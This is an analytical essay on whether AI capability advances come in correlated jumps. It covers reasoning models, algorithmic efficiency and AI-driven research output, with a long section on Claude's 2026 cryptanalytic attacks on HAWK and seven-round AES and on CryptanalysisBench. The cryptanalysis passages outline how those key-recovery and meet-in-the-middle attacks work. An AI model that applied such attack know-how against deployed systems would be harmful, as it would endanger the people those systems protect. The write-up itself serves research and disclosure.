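Real releases raise many scores at once, but by uneven amounts. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one test of hacking skill, up from its predecessor's 78.5%, and 42.4% on another, up from 30.3%. A single ability could still produce uneven gains like these, since scores rise more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. But if only one ability is changing, the ratio between the log-odds gains on two tests should be the same for any pair of models.

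*Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) includes scores that allow a rough check. FrontierSWE v2 tests programming, and RoboDojo tests control of a simulated two-armed robot.

| Comparison | FrontierSWE v2 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra | 56.3% to 65.5% (+0.39 log-odds) | 27.6% to 29.8% (+0.11) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.3% to 69.9% (+0.59 log-odds) | 27.6% to 64.9% (+1.58) |

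Relative to the gain in programming, the gain in robot control was about ten times as large in the second comparison as in the first. If the ratio from the first comparison had held, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 31% on RoboDojo, less than half its actual score. This looks like a jump in robot control on top of a more general improvement, though three models and two tests are very little evidence.

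Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity also show differences between a model's ability in one field and its overall ability. In one of Epoch's examples, a model scores 160 on mathematics and 155 overall, a gap of about four months at the recent pace of progress. These indices can't show whether a whole field has jumped ahead of the others, because Epoch scales each one to the same level as the general index.

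A strong common factor is a problem for the DeepMind argument, because a technique that raises general ability would raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and averaging cannot smooth that out. Reassurance has to come from how the factor has changed over time. It has risen at a steady rate since early 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the yearly rise nearly doubled in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared.

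## Reasoning models in 2024: one training method that raised scores on many tasks

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in 2024: o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September, and the full o1 on 17 December. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Earlier models would also work step by step if a user asked, but OpenAI trained o1 specifically to do it well. Scores in mathematics, programming and physics then rose together, which makes o1 the best recent test of whether one idea can improve performance on many tasks at once.

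### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of predicting existing text, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1's training as large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, but gives few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method more fully when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek mainly rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct.

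Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to one mathematics problem, and a program finds that four of them end in the right answer. Each right solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The training then makes the tokens in each right solution more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (its reward minus the average), and the tokens in each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.25. DeepSeek also rescales these weights by the spread of the rewards. For a programming problem, the program checks each solution by running its code against tests. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because the training makes habits that lead to right answers more common. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first was failing.

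These habits are useful beyond mathematics and programming, so practice on checkable problems could plausibly improve other kinds of reasoning too. The habits should help most on problems with many steps. In the earlier 20-step example for exact-match scores, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time reaches the right answer 12% of the time. If it catches and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99% and its success rate to 82%. On a two-step problem, the same correction raises the success rate only from 81% to 98%.

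OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard competition for American school students, and found that it rose smoothly with training compute and with time spent on each answer. So the public saw a sudden jump partly because OpenAI released only a few points on a smooth curve.

### Which scores rose

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time. The last column uses the log-odds from the previous section, so gains near 50% and near 100% are easier to compare.

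| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 3.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 63.8% | 73.9% | 0.5 |
| MMMU (university questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 0.5 |
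| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 0.3 |

In simulated programming contests on the site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

Every score in the table rose, and o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but the gains were very uneven. The gain on AIME was about eleven times the gain on MMLU. Some of that difference could come from the tests themselves, since scores rise more steeply with ability on some tests than on others. That explanation works less well within GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that all have the same format. o1 gained more on its physics questions than on its biology questions, probably because the physics questions more often need a chain of calculations, while the biology questions depend more on knowing the facts. But the set has only 19 biology questions, and o1's gain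 on them amounts to between one and two more right answers.

Writing improved least, as far as anyone measured it. In an OpenAI test, people who compared anonymized answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* adds that they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. These preferences reflect taste as well as quality, and they concern the preview version.

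The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of the training method, because o1 used far more computing power per answer. But more attempts alone would not have closed the gap. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, the model's AIME score rose only to 13.4%. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg found fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks, but they call their estimates highly uncertain. They attribute about half of the benefit to the training itself, which helps even when the model answers without long reasoning.

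The tasks that improved most needed many steps and had answers that a program could check. Many steps give a model more chances to benefit from correcting itself, and automatic checking reduces the resources needed for training. The tests in the table can't separate the effects of these two features because mathematics and programming tasks have both. A useful test would be a long task with no answer that a program could check, such as planning a novel.

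### How quickly rivals followed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, and Google and Anthropic had their own reasoning models by the end of February. Epoch AI's capability index allows a rough comparison of four developers' scores before and after they introduced reasoning models.

| Developer | Earlier model | Reasoning model | Gain in index points |
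|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview, 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | V3, 133.1 | R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek offers the cleanest comparison, because it trained R1 from the same base model as V3 and released it only 25 days later. The other pairs may differ in more than reasoning training. Ho and Berg, for instance, note that people can dispute whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Google's small gain is hard to interpret because the 90% range for the earlier Gemini model runs from 124 to 137. Still, models from three companies gained about seven points when the companies adopted the same kind of training, as expected from a correlated jump with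 a single cause.

How far ahead a breakthrough could put one developer depends partly on how quickly rivals can copy it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. According to Epoch AI, the full o1 held the top place on the index for a little over three months, while GPT-4 had held it for roughly a year. OpenAI had not published its method in detail, but seeing that the approach worked may have been enough for rivals to know what to try.

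### How large the step was

The record on the index was 126.2 (GPT-4) in March 2023 and 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in June 2024. In September o1-mini scored 136.6, slightly above o1-preview's 135.8, so the record rose by 6.6 points in twelve weeks. AI Impacts' method can convert this rise into years of progress, but the result depends heavily on which earlier rate is used as the baseline.

| Baseline | Points a year | The step in years of progress | After subtracting twelve weeks |
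|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Best non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| All record models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Best reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first row gives the largest step, but its trend line starts at GPT-4, which was itself far ahead of its predecessor. In the longer series behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the record went from 118.6 with GPT-3.5 to 125.8 with GPT-4 a year later. A trend line that starts at the top of one jump will be too shallow, which makes the next jump look bigger than it was. The third row uses the longer series and includes GPT-4's rise. The second row's baseline includes models that came out after o1, and the last row's includes only reasoning models, so a forecaster could not have extrapolated either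 trend in the summer of 2024. The fairest estimate of the step is between half a year and two years.

None of these figures comes near the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. At three points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to reach that threshold, and no model scored that high until April 2026. If the full o1 is counted as part of the same step, the record rose 12.7 points in six months, which is still only 3.7 years ahead of the slowest baseline.

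Counting years of progress is also a crude way to describe a change in speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted later scores. Across the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the index, the lines were 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and the gap widens by about eight points a year. If the new training method caused the faster growth, then within about seven months that growth had added more to the gap than the initial step.

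It's hard to be sure that one training method raised scores on many tasks in 2024. Within the same few months, developers began to use more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning, and Epoch AI does not separate the effects of these changes. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well. An index of results on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its tasks allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on such conditions. But the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

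The timing is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis estimated that the acceleration began on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% range ending in August. But the analysis required the slow and fast trend lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. If progress jumped in September, when o1-preview was released, the fast line would have to start rising earlier to reach the new level, and the estimated date would be too early.

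All of this treats index points as a fixed unit, but their spacing depends on the curve Epoch AI assumes. For that reason, *General capability* compares them to IQ points.

### Many small advances or a few deep ones

Researchers had argued about such steps long before o1. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to advance mostly through many small innovations by many teams. He argues that if progress instead came from a few large innovations, the team that found one could get far ahead of everyone else, and people worried about AI would be right to concentrate on a single dominant system.

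Hanson's evidence comes from studies of innovation in general, in which small improvements usually add up to most of the value. He also uses citations to measure how much each paper contributed. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. If machine learning research were unusually lumpy, he would expect a few of its papers to receive an unusually large share of citations. He acknowledges that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case the distribution would look the same however large the leading advances were.

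In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gave the example of locomotives, whose best performance has followed a fairly smooth curve since about 1800, with no dominant jumps. He also argued that a large insight usually needs many small ones to make it work, which spreads its effects over time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated Hanson on this for years, expects a few deep insights to matter much more. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that surpassed the company's earlier Go programs without using any human games. One general learning method had replaced a large body of human knowledge about Go and played better. Hanson replied that a single large advance is weak evidence about the usual distribution of advances, just as one big earthquake doesn't change what we know about earthquakes, though two large advances in a row would impress him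 more.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree partly about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky thinks that small changes to the brain gave humans extremely general abilities, which suggests to him that intelligence has a powerful core that someone could find. Hanson thinks that intelligence consists of many tools, most of them fairly specific, and that several modest changes to the brain together made language and culture possible. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates could change his mind.

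A reader of Hanson's post objected, on grounds that don't depend on either view, that small inputs can produce a sudden output when all of them are necessary. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. None alone produced any explosive yield, but together they took it from zero to about 22 kilotons.

A middle position is that a few underlying factors improve many tasks together, but the factors themselves grow gradually. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind leave this possibility open, because they expect the contributions to AI progress to be partly uncorrelated. The results for o1 fit this position fairly well. One method improved a wide range of tasks, and its main effect may have been on the later rate of progress.

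OpenAI's o1 fits Hanson's conclusion about concentration better than his premise about small advances. It was a larger and more general advance than one would expect from his view, and it came from one laboratory. But it built on capable base models, reinforcement learning and earlier work with step-by-step prompts, and others caught up before OpenAI could gain a decisive lead.

### Where the gains in efficiency came from

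We can't tell from a single case how lumpy AI research is, for the reason Hanson gave, so studies of many innovations are more useful. These studies mostly measure the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that matches an old one with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10. Successive gains multiply, so each one's share of total progress is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

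*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. It attributed a factor of about seven to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. That is 20% of the total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The transformer replaced older designs such as the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before.

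Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later reached a very different division in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They first removed modern improvements from small transformers one at a time and found that most had saved less than half of the computing power. Together with the switch from LSTMs, these improvements made training only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. So there was no sign of a 22,000-fold gain at small scale.

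The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. The other gain that depended on scale came from a rule for dividing that power between a larger network and more training text. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that put too much into size, until DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that both should grow equally. Extended to the scale of 2023, the results are:

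| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's scaling rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes measured | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of about 6.5, which might come from better data or many small innovations they did not test. Even if small innovations explain the whole gap, the transformer's share is still 59%.

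These figures seem to count against the view that small advances provide most of the value, but they rest on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team projected the results to training runs roughly a million times larger than those at the start of its fitted range. A modest error in the slope could greatly change the factor of 352. The two changes still accounted for a majority of the measured gains when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25%. This offers some reassurance, but it does not test whether the slopes stay constant at larger scales. The team's LSTM might also have done better with more tuning.

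A large advance can also take effect gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the level of computing power used in 2017, and 352 times as efficient at the level used in 2023. Measured in logarithms, a quarter of the transformer's contribution came after its invention, as developers bought more hardware. They conclude that algorithmic progress has come in rare large transitions with long periods of refinement between them. An outsider who measured only overall capability could miss these transitions, because steadily growing computing power would release part of each large gain gradually.

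The measured gain here also depends on the choice of baseline. If a developer keeps training the same modern design at ever larger scale, the models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and Berg's estimate that the gain from reasoning models is equivalent to that from ten times the pretraining compute. That would rank below the transformer and above Chinchilla on the table's logarithmic scale. The comparison is loose because reasoning models use more compute for each answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning on checkable answers among the important changes that nobody can properly express as efficiency gains.

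The effects of ideas and computing power are also hard to separate because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, both grew over the same years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) nevertheless attributes most progress at the frontier to computing power. Over the period it covers, the computing power behind frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient. If that division is right, even a large new idea is hard to see as a jump in aggregate capability, because growth in computing power produces much bigger and steadier gains.

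According to the same analysis, one developer can need up to 61 times as much computing power as another to reach a given level of capability. So private methods are mostly valuable for making smaller and cheaper models, rather than for keeping a large lead among the most capable ones.

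## Claude's 2026 attacks on HAWK and reduced AES: general ability behind narrow breaks

Reasoning models gained most on long problems whose answers a program can check. Many attacks on cryptographic schemes are problems of this kind, since a program can test whether a recovered key works. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had largely worked out itself. One greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition. The other speeds up the best attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. Neither affects systems in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the AES attack does not extend to the full cipher.

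### How the HAWK attack works

HAWK hides a simple grid by describing it awkwardly. A lattice has many bases, which are sets of vectors that generate all its points by addition and subtraction. In two dimensions, (2, 1) and (1, 1) generate the grid of whole-number points, and so do (1, 0) and (0, 1). The secret key is a basis like (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key gives only the squared lengths of the basis vectors (5 and 2 in this example) and their inner product (3).

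An attacker has to find combinations of the hidden vectors that are perpendicular and have length 1. This is easy in the example: the first vector minus the second has squared length 5 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 1, and twice the second minus the first also has squared length 1. It is harder for HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, because its grid has 1,024 dimensions.

Programs that search for short vectors work on smaller blocks of the lattice, and the time per block grows exponentially with the block's dimension. A common estimate for dimension β is 2^(0.292β) operations. HAWK's designers calculated that an attacker would need blocks of dimension 452 for HAWK-512, and 211 for HAWK-256, a small version they published as a challenge.

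A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that takes every lattice point to a lattice point, such as turning a square grid by 90 degrees. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown, in *HAWK*, that anyone who knew a symmetry beyond the obvious ones could reduce key recovery to a problem at most half the size, which would halve the bits of security. They left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry from the public key.

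Claude found one by comparing the secret key with an altered copy. The entries of a HAWK key are polynomials in a symbol ζ, such as 3 + 2ζ − ζ³. Replacing ζ by −ζ flips the sign of every odd power, giving 3 − 2ζ + ζ³. Let B be the secret key, a 2 × 2 table of such polynomials, and let τ(B) be the copy with the signs flipped. The attack looks for

V = B⁻¹ τ(B)

The attacker doesn't know B, but V has to satisfy linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The solutions to these equations form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. In 2023, Léo Ducas, who co-designed HAWK, published a method for finding short vectors in lattices of nearly this shape. Straznickas and Weis adapted his method in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the technical paper on the attack, and proved that blocks of dimension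 n/2 + 1 are enough, where n is the number in the version's name. V supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles' procedure turns that into a working key.

Earlier attacks on this kind of problem replaced ζ with 1/ζ instead. In the same construction, that choice gives a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions rather than n, so much of the gain comes from trying a different substitution.

| Version | Block dimension before | Block dimension after | Cost before | Cost after | Bits lost |
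|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^62 | 2^38 | 24 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

The work estimates for HAWK-256 come from the simple formula and cover one block, while those for the larger versions count logic gates over the whole attack. Anthropic's announcement uses 2^64 as the starting figure for HAWK-256, which makes the loss 26 bits.

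Straznickas and Weis recovered the keys of two HAWK-256 users simulated with the official software. Each recovery took a few hours on a 96-core server. Three hours on all 96 cores at 2.5 GHz would be about 2^51 clock cycles, so the figure of 2^38 is useful for comparing attacks but does not count machine operations. The two larger versions of HAWK remain far too hard to break in practice.

### How close other researchers were

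Anthropic estimates that the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

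Claude broke HAWK by applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and the attack needed no new kind of mathematics. Saarinen notes in a 2026 conference talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas recalls three or four earlier attempts that came very close to Claude's attack on HAWK, and van Gent thinks his work with Pulles was only one modest step short. Ducas thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step.

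Human researchers reached similar results later the same week. On 30 July, Mureau and Pellet-Mary presented an attack by a different route in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK* and mentioned another by Hengyi Luo. Both are weaker than Claude's attack because they need blocks of dimension 385 for HAWK-512, while Claude's needs 257. But Mureau and Pellet-Mary's method also extends to related lattice problems that Claude's does not address. All three attacks lead to lattices of very similar shape, which Mureau and Pellet-Mary think probably indicates a hidden connection.

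Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, so its lead over these human results may have been only a month or two. Without the announcement, the human results might have come later, since news of a successful attack can encourage others to finish theirs.

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July. Doubling the key size would restore its security, but Ducas says a secure version is no longer efficient enough to compete.

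AI had also helped to refute a stronger claim about HAWK earlier that month. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would recover keys in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version with n = 8 and in none of 51 trials with n = 16.

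Fifty-one trials are too few to show a decline from a success rate below 1%. The number of ideal classes in a related number system, which governs the chance of success, gave better evidence. It rose from about 242 to about 87,000 when n doubled, much too fast for a polynomial-time attack. Cong Ling, one of Nelson's co-authors, accepted that one assumption was invalid and wrote that AI had outpaced his group in both cases.

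### Seven rounds of AES

AES scrambles data by repeating the same operation, called a round. Each additional round makes an attack much harder. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best known attacks take roughly 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to judge how much safety margin the full ten provide.

Claude improved a meet-in-the-middle attack, which stores a huge table of intermediate results and then looks for matches. In earlier versions, the attacker had to try 256 possible values of one unknown during the lookup. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try them.

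As a simpler example, if someone adds the same unknown amount to every number in a list, the differences between neighbouring numbers stay the same, so you can recognize the list from its differences without guessing the amount.

The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude found other savings. Overall the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of 7.6 to 9.6 bits. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At 16 bytes each, that is about 6 × 10^32 bytes, which nobody could produce or store.

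The human contribution was mostly to encourage Claude and refuse easier work. In its first runs, Claude reported that it had found nothing because the cipher was too well studied. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need prompting, then suggested seven rounds as the target. The researcher sent three more substantive messages over the next three days, turning down a switch to a different cipher in one of them. Claude had the idea within about a week, again at a cost of roughly $100,000.

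Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. Nobody can run that attack, whereas anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the program on a fresh key.

### CryptanalysisBench

Two successes are little evidence of how often a model succeeds. *CryptanalysisBench* provides better evidence, with 191 tasks covering ciphers, hash functions, signatures and other schemes. Practical attacks already existed for 49 of them. The other 142 had none that could run within the benchmark's limits, so the benchmark includes weakened versions as well as the originals.

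The benchmark gives an AI agent a scheme's source code and two hours to write an attack program. A separate program holds the secret keys and answers only the requests that the rules allow. The benchmark then runs the attack against fresh keys. An attack that only has to distinguish between two possibilities must be right in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

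Each model had two tries at every task:

| Model | Schemes with known attacks (49) | Other schemes, any version (142) | Real cryptanalysis of the easiest weakened versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 38 |

The last column excludes programming bugs and mistakes that Fluri and colleagues made when they weakened the schemes. On the hardest weakened versions, Mythos 5 still had about eight successes in that column, while each of the others had about one.

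Together, the models broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited bugs in the reference software, and two exploited gaps in the written specifications. Only the other two, against SpoC and KINDI, exposed flaws in the designs themselves.

SpoC encrypts messages and detects tampering. One version skips an initial scrambling step when a message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker can combine the results of one empty message and one short message to learn the cipher's whole internal state, then run the scrambling backwards to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently. Mythos 5 also found an attack on KINDI, a public-key scheme, that exposed an error in the designers' security proof. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw.

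The results on the 49 schemes with known attacks are harder to interpret, because those attacks may have been in the models' training data. Fluri and colleagues examined the records of successful runs and found that about 78% of each model's breaks exploited the scheme's design rather than a software bug. They could not always tell from the records whether a model had remembered an attack or worked it out. On the old cipher FEAL-4, the Claude models named the classic attack before reading far into the code. On another scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles.

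AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, offers a cleaner test because an efficient attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the disclosed training cutoffs of the models tested. The attack applies when someone reuses one secret with several public values, and it gets harder with fewer values. The published method works with only 11 values and takes about 33 hours.

Six models tried to derive an attack. Two succeeded with unlimited values, and two others succeeded with both 150 and 25, but none succeeded with 15 or 11. Every success used an elementary method. The two models that needed only 25 values also combined pairs of equations so that the secret cancels out, a trick missing from the published paper. The models can evidently derive attacks they have not read about, but none rediscovered the paper's main technique, which is a deeper idea.

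### From a break to the ability behind it

The 26 bits of security that HAWK-256 lost measure how far HAWK's designers had overestimated its security, not how much Claude had improved. The same discovery takes 106 bits from HAWK-1024, although the idea is equally hard to find in both cases and only the size of the key differs. The designers' error existed before anyone used Claude to look for it, and a human who had found the symmetry in 2023 would have removed just as many bits.

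The AES result supports the same conclusion. The attack cost about as much as the one on HAWK and took longer, but it gained fewer than ten bits, partly because people had been studying AES for 25 years.

More recently, Saarinen used AI assistance to solve five challenges left over from a 2023–24 contest on McEliece, a code-based encryption scheme. The hardest challenge anyone solved before the deadline was labelled 83 bits. Saarinen solved one labelled 252 bits in about six minutes on a laptop. However, the label reflects only the work a crude brute-force search would take, and his method suits the unusual parameters of certain challenges. It does not break Classic McEliece, the version proposed for real use.

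A break shows that the system could find that attack with the help and resources it had. A steadily improving model can become able to do this in one release, just as it can go from failing a fixed test to passing it.

To judge general ability from one success, we need to know how many attempts failed. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of improving the best attack on any given target. If researchers try it on 50 unrelated targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. For a model with a 30% chance per target, the chance of at least one success is practically 100%. Someone who hears only that a model succeeded can hardly tell which of the two it was, although one is six times as likely as the other to succeed on the next target.

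Anthropic calls the attacks on HAWK and AES its strongest results so far. It also reports progress on five other targets, but doesn't say on how many Claude found nothing. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version of the 24-round cipher LEA needed 2^86 work, and Claude's takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on six rounds of the 32-round cipher Serpent. Its gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than tenfold. When Anthropic announced these five attacks, it had not published full details of them and was still working out the limits of the LEA attack.

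The breadth of Claude's attacks is better evidence of ability than the size of any one break. The hash functions of 2004 and 2005 were broken together because they shared a design. HAWK and AES have almost no mathematics in common, so a shared weakness can't explain why Claude made progress on both. The likely common causes are the model's general skill, the software around it and the money spent.

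To isolate the model's contribution, researchers need to keep the targets and the budget fixed and change only the model. *CryptanalysisBench* does this for several versions of Claude on the 49 schemes with known attacks:

| Model line | Schemes broken by successive versions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0 (version 4.5) |
| Claude Sonnet | 9 (4.5), 34 (4.6), 37 (5) |
| Claude Opus | 30 (4.6), 34 (4.7), 36 (4.8) |
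| Claude Mythos | 42 (5) |

Sonnet went from breaking 9 schemes to breaking 34 after one change of model, which is a correlated jump. Better programming could explain much of the improvement without any leap in mathematical insight, because Sonnet 4.5 had often identified the right weakness but could not turn it into a working program. The 49 schemes also amount to fewer than 49 independent problems. All five models in the main comparison broke the same 24, and most of those attacks belong to a few families, such as forgeries that exploit how a scheme marks the end of a message.

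A longer time limit can produce a similar effect without any change of model. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, the number it broke rose from 42 to 47 of the 49 schemes, and from 61 to 75 of the other 142. Across all versions of the schemes, it solved 57 tasks it had failed in the shorter run and failed 12 it had solved. In about 49 of the 57, the shorter run had already found the weakness. The new successes included SIKE, which Mythos 5 broke after 8.9 hours using Castryck and Decru's published attack.

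Anthropic does not report giving an older model the same 60 hours and $100,000 to attack HAWK, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the newer model and how much from the time and money spent.

Attacks that are easy to check are also overrepresented in the evidence. *CryptanalysisBench* counts only attack programs that run and succeed, and Anthropic says most of its recent effort has gone into verifying Claude's results. A model equally good at theoretical attacks would have fewer confirmed successes with them, because each could take people weeks to verify.

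Even a high success rate across cryptanalysis would therefore mainly show ability on problems with a clear target and a reliable test. On HAWK, people had already chosen the target, and van Gent and Pulles had shown what kind of symmetry to look for. Claude's success is weaker evidence about whether a model could have found that direction without their work.

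## AI research in 2026: large gains on single tasks and the overall pace

Unlike the attack on HAWK, much of AI research starts without a chosen target and has no program that can confirm success, so someone has to pick the question, decide which experiments to run and judge whether the results mean anything. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of this work their models were doing. Some figures for single tasks had grown more than tenfold in about a year, while most estimates of the overall pace of progress were between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier rate.

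### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude.

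Claude also wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into production code in May 2026, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The count relies on software that traces lines to their author, and some of the remaining lines were also machine-generated.

Engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the daily total for 2024. So most of Claude's code seems to have added to what people were already producing. Some of it was work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Work that people had left undone is probably worth less per line than the work they had chosen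 to do first.

This matters for an argument by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. He assumes that each line of code is as good as one from before 2025, and every economic model he tried then implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

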